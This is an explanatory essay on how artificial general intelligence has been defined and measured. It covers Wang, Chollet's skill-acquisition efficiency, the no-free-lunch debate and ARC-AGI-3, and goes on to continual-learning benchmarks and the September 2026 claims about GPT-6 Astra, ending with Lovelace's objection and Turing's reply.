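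Wang wants a working definition of AI, one that gives a research project its goal. A dictionary definition would instead report how people use the term, and would amount to whatever AI researchers do. He takes four requirements for a good working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: it should stay close to common usage, set a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. These requirements can conflict, and he admits that researchers will weight them differently.

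Legg and Hutter, who knew an earlier version of this definition, thought that adding limits on resources was "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if real machines always face such limits, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

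Wang names the conditions under which intelligence is needed at all. He doesn't score intelligence per gram of brain, so the rat, though a good argument against such scoring, doesn't apply to his definition. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he also rejects the suggestion that researchers could first solve the problem with unlimited resources and add the limits later. He argues that the various shortages are aspects of one problem, so assuming some of them away doesn't produce an easier version of it. This seems right for anyone designing a machine, because deciding what to think about is a large part of doing a job well, and an agent that can consider everything never has to make that decision. Legg and Hutter still have a point about the word "intelligent", since hardly anyone would refuse to apply it to AIXI if AIXI existed.

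A bigger weakness of Wang's definition is that it doesn't specify how good the results have to be. A system could adapt constantly and still be very bad at bookkeeping. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, accepts most of his account but suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts.

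### Skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) wanted a definition of intelligence that would also produce a usable test. He objected that AI researchers kept measuring skill, when a developer can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task without making it any better at learning. They can build in prior knowledge, by having engineers write their own solution into the program, or they can add training data.

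Chollet's example of the second way is a program that stores situations with the right response to each and, when it meets a new situation, copies the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data this program could master any video game, but it would handle something really different no better after a billion examples than after a hundred. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked much like this. OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players, though only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

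This offers a reasonable explanation for why people dismiss each new achievement of AI. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well has shown a general ability to learn. A chess program hasn't shown that ability, because its engineers did much of the learning. In Chollet's view, a program that only records an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the paper a mathematician writes a proof on.

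He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains for what it started with and what it went through. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes this amount to a system's score:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The terms all depend on the shortest program that does a task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system already has, in effect, before it starts to practise. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising, relative to the program's length. If a fast learner grasps a task after ten lessons, the next ninety don't count as experience, but all hundred count for a slow learner who needed them. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that handles the practice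 cases perfectly.

Chollet illustrates this kind of difficulty with points on a line. During practice, the system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but it fails in the test, where −0.1 is also true. A program that stored both practice points and gave each new point the label of its nearest neighbour would have been right, though that program is longer. If the simplest rule from practice always worked in the test, the difficulty would be zero and the task would provide no information about intelligence.

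Legg and Hutter's preference for simple explanations conflicts less with Chollet's warning than it seems to. They reward an agent for finding the simplest account of the world that fits what it has seen. Chollet warns against keeping only the simplest behaviour that has worked so far, because an agent that discards whatever it hasn't yet needed may be unprepared for new situations.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 at bookkeeping, a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both started with priors of 0.1. One needed experience of 0.3 and the other 0.7. The first scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1, and the second 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A performance test would score them equally, but on Chollet's measure the first is twice as intelligent. This efficiency concerns information, not hardware, so the argument about the rat does not apply to it. Legg and Hutter note that their measure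 also favours agents that learn quickly from data.

Large language models are hard to place in this scheme. A model that learns an invented notation from three examples has used very little experience, but everything it absorbed in training counts as priors. Only the priors relevant to the notation count against it, and nobody can say exactly how much of its knowledge is relevant. Chollet concedes that measuring priors in full is generally impractical and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors. He also defines his terms using the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute exactly.

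Chollet's formula also leaves out learning that carries over from one task to the next. To keep the formula simple, he assumes that the system starts each task with only what was built in. A machine that learned very well within each task and forgot everything afterwards could therefore score very high, although Hendrycks and colleagues would give it zero for memory storage. Chollet notes that his framework could be extended to lifelong learning, and it would have to be if AGI is to mean a machine that builds up skills over years.

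*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet would probably not object, since he presents his definition as useful, not as the only true one.

### Any skill a human can learn

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that small numbers of things can be counted. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't program the answers in advance.

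Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn any skill people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can". This definition replaces a formula that nobody can compute with a comparison that people can at least attempt. It uses human abilities to set both the range of tasks and the standard of efficiency.

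The newest version of the test puts people and machines into unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the aim, and counts how many actions they take to win. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%. The test doesn't limit how long a system can reason between moves, so a system could learn from as little experience as a person does while using far more electricity.

Developers can train a model to do well even on a test of learning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened, by accident or design, with the first two versions of ARC. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until little in the private test set is new to it. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers and referred in its reasoning to the colours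 that ARC assigns to those numbers, although nobody had told it about them. This is fairly strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material before, but it doesn't show how much that contributed to its score. A test of learning has to keep changing, because a score on an old version may measure skill gained in training instead.

### Is any intelligence general?

A more radical objection is that no learner can be good at everything, so these definitions describe something that cannot exist. The mathematical version rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert helped prove in the 1990s. They imply that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

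Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences. A learner that always repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and one that always picks the opposite digit is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally common, no strategy can beat a coin toss, so seeing the first two digits doesn't help.

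Now suppose that 000 and 111 each turn up three times as often as any other sequence. Out of every twelve sequences, the learner that repeats the last digit gets eight right on average, and the other gets four. The sequences now have a pattern, and a learner whose assumptions suit it does better. Legg and Hutter reply to the theorems along these lines. Their formula, unlike the theorems, doesn't count all problems equally.

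That reply works only if the weights resemble the world we live in, and there is some reason to think that this world does favour learners. Chollet points out that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, very unlike a uniform mixture of all conceivable problems. He adds that a system has to make assumptions about data to learn anything from it. Our inborn assumptions about objects, space and cause let us learn so quickly. A general learner therefore needs assumptions that hold across most of the world it will meet, which is much less demanding than succeeding at every possible problem.

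Humans may not meet even that demand. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that "there is no such thing as AGI" because human intelligence is nowhere near general. He imagines a device that scrambles the roughly one million nerve fibres running from each eye to the brain, always in the same way, so that every signal still arrives but in the wrong place. LeCun is sure that nobody would ever learn to see as well as we do with this device, even if it were fitted in infancy, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. He thinks we feel general only because we can't imagine the tasks that lie beyond us.

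Chollet's examples also suggest that human intelligence is general only within a limited range of tasks. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They handle puzzles about packing shapes very well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can learn to swim, climb and play basketball, and people who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, but this doesn't mean the human body is suited to the surface of Venus.

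Yampolskiy responds by distinguishing human-level AI from AGI, terms that people often use interchangeably. Human-level AI can learn what humans can learn, while an AGI in his sense can learn anything that any agent could learn. By these definitions, people are not general intelligences, and AGI is the same as superintelligence. As evidence that some tasks are beyond human ability, he lists things that narrow systems could already do in 2020, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or judging from a retinal image whether someone smokes.

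The distinction is useful, but it doesn't support everything he concludes from it. Choosing a definition can't show how fast machines will improve, yet he writes that the debate about how suddenly superintelligence would follow AGI resolves itself "from definitions". If AGI means superintelligence, the same debate is then about how long the step from human-level AI to AGI will take. He also argues that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorems by choosing among many algorithms, but a procedure for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorems cover it too.

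LeCun and Chollet make a strong case against universal intelligence, meaning a learner that could master any task, but they don't rule out a more modest kind of generality. LeCun also allows that there may be such a thing as human-level AI, and Chollet thinks it unsound to aim for AGI in an absolute sense but reasonable to aim for a system with the same range as people. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI by this human range. Wang and Goertzel's older definition, the potential to solve any problem in any domain given proper experience, withstands the argument against universal intelligence only if "any domain" means any domain with patterns that the system can learn.

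### What a learning definition leaves open

If a machine scored 100% on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, you could look up what it had done, such as how it did on exams and how many card-sorting errors it made. Learning definitions give a forecaster less information. In the example with three environments, the specialist scored 0.25 overall by getting 1 in A and 0 in B and C. A machine that got 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 1 in C would also score 0.25, so even with only three environments, someone who knew only the overall score couldn't tell which machine they had.

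The ARC Prize Foundation's definition is more informative because it sets a minimum. A machine that meets it can learn bookkeeping with about as much practice as a person needs. The definition doesn't specify whether the machine will ever practise bookkeeping, and it sets no upper limit, so the machine might also learn things that no human could.

In Chollet's theory, the gap is deliberate. He cares most about generalization to situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. He describes the most flexible learners as adapting to "unknown unknowns" across an unspecified range of tasks. A developer who could list in advance everything the system would face could also build in the solutions, and the system would earn little credit for them under Chollet's formula. He does want test designers to measure statistically how well success on a test predicts success at real work.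 People could then make forecasts from a score, but the evidence would have to come from experiments, not from the definition.

These definitions describe the learning rule U, which turns a system's experience into new parameters θ and new stored notes s. The system's abilities a year from now will depend on its θ and s at that time, which depend on every experience it has until then. If a company ran two copies of the same AGI for a year, one in an accounts department and one in a hospital, they would end up with the same U but very different abilities.

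## Do today's AI systems learn for themselves, and is any of them an AGI?

If a company put two copies of a 2026 language model into those two departments for a year, their parameters θ would still be identical. Any difference in what they could do would come from the notes and records in their stores, s. So present systems can learn from their work, but not by changing their parameters, which is how they gained most of their ability.

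A system can gain ability in four ways:

| Source of ability | What changes | How long it lasts | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before release | The parameters, θ | As long as people use that model | All large language models |
| In-context learning | Only the model's current input | Until that input is gone | All large language models |
| Notes and skills in the harness | The store, s | As long as the harness keeps them | Standard in agents such as Codex and Claude Cowork |
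| Parameter updates after release | θ again | Until later updates overwrite them | Mostly research |

Developers also train and release new versions of their models. But engineers decide what each new version learns from, so this is closer to replacing a worker than to a worker gaining experience.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its September 2026 model, illustrates why agents need notes. A long job eventually fills the model's context window. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to handle this by summarizing the work so far, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. With Astra, Codex can keep running notes instead, and the model can search earlier context windows for anything the notes left out.

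*Continual Learning Exam* sorts this kind of learning into five tiers by how much the agent does for itself. At the lowest tier, engineers write rules in advance that determine what the agent learns from, when it updates and what it keeps. At the second, the agent makes those decisions itself, but only within a familiar family of tasks. At the third, it can make them in unfamiliar fields without a new procedure for each. The top two tiers cover original research. The paper places Codex and Claude Cowork at the lowest tier, with signs of the second. A self-learning machine that could take up both chess and bookkeeping would need to be at the third.

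### Why the parameters stay fixed

Catastrophic forgetting is one reason to leave a working model's parameters alone, and researchers have several partial remedies for it. *Continual Learning Exam* traces the main ones to 2016 and 2017. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. Regularisation penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Distillation trains the network to keep giving its old answers while it learns new ones. Expansion adds fresh parameters for the new material. More recent methods freeze the large model and train a small set of extra parameters for each task.

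If the makers of the house-price program replayed Paris sales during the month of village sales, its single parameter would settle somewhere in between and be wrong about both places. A second parameter for villages would solve the problem if the program could tell which one to use. A language model has vastly more parameters, but it still has difficulty sharing them between tasks and knowing which knowledge applies.

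Some systems adjust their parameters in use. In test-time training, the system turns the material it is given into a small training exercise and updates its parameters before answering. Given a puzzle with three solved examples, it can hide one and practise predicting it from the other two. The ARC Prize Foundation credits this technique with a breakthrough in its 2024 competition, a score of 53.5% on the private puzzles of the first ARC test. The 2025 winners, a team from Nvidia, used it with a fairly small model of four billion parameters and scored 24% on the harder second version. This is real learning from very little data, but it counts as continual learning only if the system keeps the adjustment and uses it later.

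Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thinks catastrophic forgetting is a smaller obstacle than most people suppose. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with Sutton and a former student, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The algorithm was a response to a related problem, that networks often become worse at learning the longer they train. It keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so they can learn something else.

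That second problem appears in experiments reported in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025). The experiments used a task that rewards a network for continuing to learn. Deep nonlinear networks, the broad class that includes language models, struggled to keep learning. Deep linear networks, which can represent far less, did better and improved with size. Because the task is synthetic, the result is weak evidence of how a commercial model would fare, but it is a reason to doubt that a developer could just leave training switched on.

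Evidence about real work is also scarce. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning Bench* that researchers usually judge such methods by how well the updated model predicts text, whether it absorbed some inserted facts, or how well it does on a new task with a prepared training set. None of these directly measures whether a system gets better at a job while doing it.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

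The best evidence that a frozen model can work out something new comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they tested every game with random play to make sure that no one could pass the later levels by luck.

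The foundation set the human standard by paying 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with ten people assigned to each game. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that an ordinary person could solve them all. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which is a somewhat tougher standard than the median among everyone who tried.

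A machine's score on a level is, up to a cap, the square of its efficiency:

score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. This severe formula partly explains the low scores in March, since a system could have finished some levels using many more actions than the human baseline and still scored close to zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%.

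Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. In a run with the second harness, Astra scored 98.6%, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged about half as many actions per level as the baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but it accepts that Astra passed the human level by this measure.

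Astra's notes show some of how it did this. In one game, it tracked the lengths of several coloured mechanisms in a private shorthand, using a few characters to record a whole sequence of moves that extended one and retracted another. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Nobody had designed a procedure for that game. Building a model of an unknown situation, testing it and fixing it is a large part of what people mean by learning.

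### Two harnesses and two scores

Astra had the same parameters in both runs. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need on the next move. The other harness uses features OpenAI provides for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

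With the standard harness, the model retains little more than its own notes from one move to the next, so its score depends heavily on how good those notes are. OpenAI's harness also retains the model's earlier reasoning. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while OpenAI's gives a better idea of what a customer could get out of Astra.

Memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. Using OpenAI's harness with the reasoning setting off, Astra scored 96.7%, compared with 62.7% using the standard harness at maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made this point and corrected a widespread comparison that TNW had also published. The comparison set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%,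 which is still an enormous improvement.

OpenAI says its settings do not target ARC-AGI-3, and they helped across the whole set of private games, so the higher score should not be dismissed as a trick of the harness. Researchers at Duke University had earlier built a harness around three of the public games, with strategies that suited particular games. It took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither of Astra's scores rules out that it had trained on many games of this general kind, which the foundation suspects happened with its first two tests.

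The standard harness is probably the more relevant test for a machine that learns on its own over months. No system can keep all of its reasoning over a year of work, so such a machine will have to rely on what it chose to record. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

ARC Prize also lists limits that apply to both scores. Unlike most real work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The games are also short, with the median human attempt lasting 7.4 minutes. Like Chollet's formula, the test doesn't measure whether what a system learns lasts beyond the task. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted.

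### Getting better at a job

*Continual Learning Bench*, released by Asawa and colleagues in June 2026, is designed to test learning that carries over from one piece of work to the next. It covers software engineering, radio signals, disease outbreaks, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Each task is a series of related problems with a hidden pattern that a system can discover along the way but could not have known from training.

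In the database task, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored in tables with unhelpful names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and nothing in the database explains this. An agent that remembers the difference needs fewer exploratory queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database's owners rename tables and change formats, so the agent has to unlearn some of what it knew.

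A high score on such a task could just mean that a system was good to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. The difference in reward is the gain. To compare fields, they divide it by the room there was for improvement:

normalized gain = (reward with experience − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without)

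An agent that scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it has a normalized gain of (40 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 25%, because it made a quarter of the possible improvement. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only its full history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%.

Specialised memory systems mostly did worse than this plain approach. With GPT-5.4, the full history gave a gain of 20.1%. A notepad that the model maintained itself gave 7.8%, and ACE, which keeps an evolving playbook of lessons, gave 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, had about the same gain as the full history, at 20.2%, but a lower total reward. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But these results give little sign that adding a memory system makes a model a better learner than letting it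 reread everything.

Agents often settled on a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed it was wrong. GPT-5.4, given its full history, improved while conditions stayed the same but carried over almost nothing when they changed. No system learned the hidden structure of the epidemiology task, even though experts had judged it learnable. Results were much better in sales forecasting, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gain of 65.1%.

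These figures will soon be out of date. The only OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.4, which had scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 six months before Astra's large gain. The test also included two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The theoretical maximum may also be unattainable, because any learner needs some trial and error to discover a pattern. Most series have only tens of problems, so rereading everything is still feasible, but it would not be after a year.

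*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests newer models on longer work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job. In one, an engineer maintains an open-source processor design. The agent first lists which bug fixes affect the company's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, gets them through a security review and writes the warnings for customers. Each assignment draws on earlier ones, and the agent must pass each one before seeing the next.

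The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels when it could revise each failed submission once. It completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 33.2% in Codex. The 17 combinations of model and harness also included Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and several Chinese models. The harness made a big difference here too, with the same six models averaging 28.2% in one harness and 16.8% in another.

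The 47.7% score understates how much of the attempted work the agent got right, because every level after a failure also counts as failed, even though the agent never reaches it. Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels and, at each later step, between about two-thirds and 85% of the levels it reached. A single miss fails a level, and a level has 27 checklist items on average. An agent that got each item right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a level of that length only 44% of the time. The test therefore measures reliability at least as much as learning.

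Feedback and a second try raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence of learning, because some of the improvement may come just from trying again. *Continual Learning Exam* itself suggests the missing comparison, wiping the agent's notes before each task to see how much worse it does.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran a comparison of that type in November. Their agents built prediction models for one dataset after another, usually with 30 minutes for each, and either kept their history and files or started afresh every time. All five agents, including the recent Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, found good solutions sooner when they kept their history, but their final work was not reliably better. A quarter of the way through the time, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points out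 of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and Opus 5 and Sol finished slightly worse on average than the copies that had started afresh. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so small differences mean little, but the shrinking lead is clear.

Results for notes were more encouraging in a test in simulated homes. In *EmbodiedCLBench*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents try two simple chores, such as putting a cup on a table, before a harder one that combined similar steps. Success on the hard chores rose from about 10% without practice to above 30% with it. Agents did about as well with a short written summary of what they had learned as with the full record. However, one practice chore gave most of the benefit and further practice brought no consistent improvement, whereas people usually keep improving for longer.

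None of these four tests includes Astra. They show that frozen models from 2026 can learn from experience, often quickly, but soon stop benefiting and are poor at revising what they have learned.

### Does an agent have to keep learning?

Sutton and Khurram Javed regard this as a fundamental fault and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of new ideas rather than adjustments. He says large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In the design he proposed in 2025, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises, every component keeps learning, and the system also learns how fast each parameter should change.

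Javed and Sutton base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that in many decision problems, the agent "is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", in the wording given by *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An agent that small can't store the right response to every situation, so it has to use approximations that suit its present circumstances and replace them as circumstances change. They think bigger computers won't remove the problem, because the world will remain far larger than any agent. For example, no training set can contain next year's tax rules or the future customers a bookkeeper will have to deal with.

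Lewandowski and colleagues formalised this mathematically. They model the world as a computation like Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules update every cell of an endless grid. The agent is a finite pattern in that grid, so however large it is, it is always smaller than its world. They define a goal called interactivity, on which an agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but becomes predictable to the agent as it learns from its past. Under this goal, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could have.

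The result depends a great deal on the goal. Interactivity rewards an agent for continually finding new things to learn, so it is not surprising that an agent pursuing it should never stop learning. A fixed program may be enough for someone who only wants their invoices filed correctly, if invoices don't change much. But the mathematics shows that making an agent that pursues interactivity larger doesn't remove its need to keep learning. That matters for AGI because a machine meant to do any human job can't rely on the world staying the same.

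One way to resist the conclusion that present models are on the wrong track is to deny that the world is too big for a model to learn in advance. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different AI models are converging on a shared picture of reality as they improve. If training on enough varied data captures the rules that generate the world, an agent could handle new situations without further training. But an agent that knew those rules could still lack facts it needs. For example, a model that understood accounting perfectly would not know what a particular client had bought last week.

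The other reply is that an agent must keep learning but can do so by changing its store, s, instead of its parameters. The big world argument shows that something has to keep changing, but not where the changes have to be kept.

In-context learning makes this reply plausible. Gwern Branwen's essay *Scaling Hypothesis* describes how OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 did arithmetic, translated and unscrambled anagrams after seeing examples in its prompt, although it had been trained only to predict the next word. A store of notes outside the model can also grow far larger than the model, and adding a note doesn't overwrite any parameters. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a frozen model can work out from its current input and its notes.

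The results from longer work are the main difficulty for this reply. Agents in *Continual Learning Bench* often failed to use relevant experience that was available to them, and Qin and colleagues conclude that retaining experience and using it well are separate abilities. A frozen model also reads its thousandth note with the same θ as its first, so it can get better at interpreting its notes only by writing more notes about how to interpret them. Newer models may well manage this. A direct test would give the same model the same experience, once as notes and once as parameter updates, but Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that learn through context and memory, and *Continual Learning Exam* kept all parameters fixed. On present evidence, notes are enough for learning a game or a set of chores, but it is still unclear whether they are enough for learning a profession.

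### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman told interviewers that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, perhaps with Astra. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He and Jensen Huang could cite two results. Within six months, the leading score on a test of learning had risen from below 1% to nearly 100%, and Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Very few people could match the FrontierMath result, and no earlier system had achieved both.

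Since neither man named a definition, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Some of these need a body, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For Turing's imitation game, the Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It found no direct test of Astra for several proposed aspects of general intelligence. In his reply to Huang, Gary Marcus pointed to a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. By their standard, an AGI should manage at least eight.

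It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra is an AGI.

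OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Brockman emphasised Astra's ability to use a computer, and said it is often superhumanly fast at spreadsheets and forms. But Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which collects long assignments from many industries. Both tests are meant to be hard, and OpenAI compares Astra only with other models, so we can't tell from the scores how it would rank among human workers, though they suggest that someone would have to check its work. TNW also reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced, and that Astra did worse on a benchmark weighted by economic value. There is therefore no good reason to date AGI, as the charter defines it, to this release.

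Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definition. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she argues that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. She does not think Astra is an AGI, because she considers no definition stable enough to judge it by. This is somewhat overstated, since several definitions are precise enough to give at least a provisional answer, even if people disagree about which one to use.

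The ten-part test of Hendrycks and colleagues shows most clearly that no current AI system is an AGI. An AGI must score 100%, which requires recalling facts without inventing any. According to TNW, Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model. Astra's ability to store long-term memories is also doubtful. It can find details in a very long input almost perfectly, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat that as a substitute for stored memory, and they would probably view the notes in Codex the same way.

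Astra has a stronger claim to being an AGI under Google DeepMind's levels. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and Astra might qualify because it is far above that level in mathematics and much of programming. Testing this would require giving Astra and a sample of people the same broad set of tasks, and the high scores in Astra's launch post are no substitute for that comparison. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects it would reveal embarrassing gaps. He told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't.

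Definitions based on learning give Brockman and Huang their best argument. Wang's definition requires adapting without enough knowledge or time, which Astra does to some extent in every new game, though Wang sets no pass mark. The ARC Prize Foundation's definition does set one, which is to learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. Astra meets the efficiency standard on these games if only actions are counted. But "any skill" covers far more than grid puzzles, as Walsh also pointed out, and it includes skills that take people years to acquire. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for that is lacking. ARC Prize has no obvious reason to play down a success on its own test, so its refusal to make the claim carries some weight.

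## Why can a learner's future abilities not be read off its design?

ARC Prize ran Astra on its games and discovered that it could master them. Nobody could have worked out the score from the model's design alone. A learner's abilities come from the combination of its learning rule, experience and computing power. Designers write the learning rule but usually know much less about the experience. Even when they know all of it, they may have no quicker way to find out what the machine will be able to do than to let it learn.

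The house-price program, which closes a tenth of the gap after every sale, is small enough to show this exactly. If the parameter starts at 2,000 euros per square metre in a city where every home sells for 2,500, its value after n sales is

2,500 − 500 × 0.9ⁿ

That comes to about 2,326 after ten sales and about 2,497 after fifty. In villages where homes sell for 1,000, fifty sales would take the same program down to about 1,005. Someone who knows only the rule can't give any of these numbers.

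Once you know the prices and the number of sales, though, the formula gives you the parameter without any training. So learning doesn't by itself make a machine unpredictable. The trouble with a large language model is that nobody has a comparable formula that starts from the design and the training data and ends with whether the model can do bookkeeping. (Scaling laws predict a model's average error, which is a different matter.)

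### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that it could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." If this is true of every machine, builders can list all of a machine's abilities by listing the orders they know how to give it.

Turing answered several versions of the objection in 1950. One was that a machine never does anything really new, and he replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from what someone taught them. Another was that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said machines surprised him frequently, often because he had calculated hastily and made mistakes. He expected critics to respond that these surprises came from him and that the machine deserved no credit for them.

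Turing thought people expect machines not to surprise them because they assume that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment. He believed philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this assumption. The rules of chess fit on a page, but people have spent centuries finding out what follows from them. Similarly, we know how to instruct a machine to learn, but that doesn't tell us what it will have learned a year later.

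Watching a machine from outside may not help much in predicting what it will do either. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one. He defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier replies. Someone with the code could calculate them.

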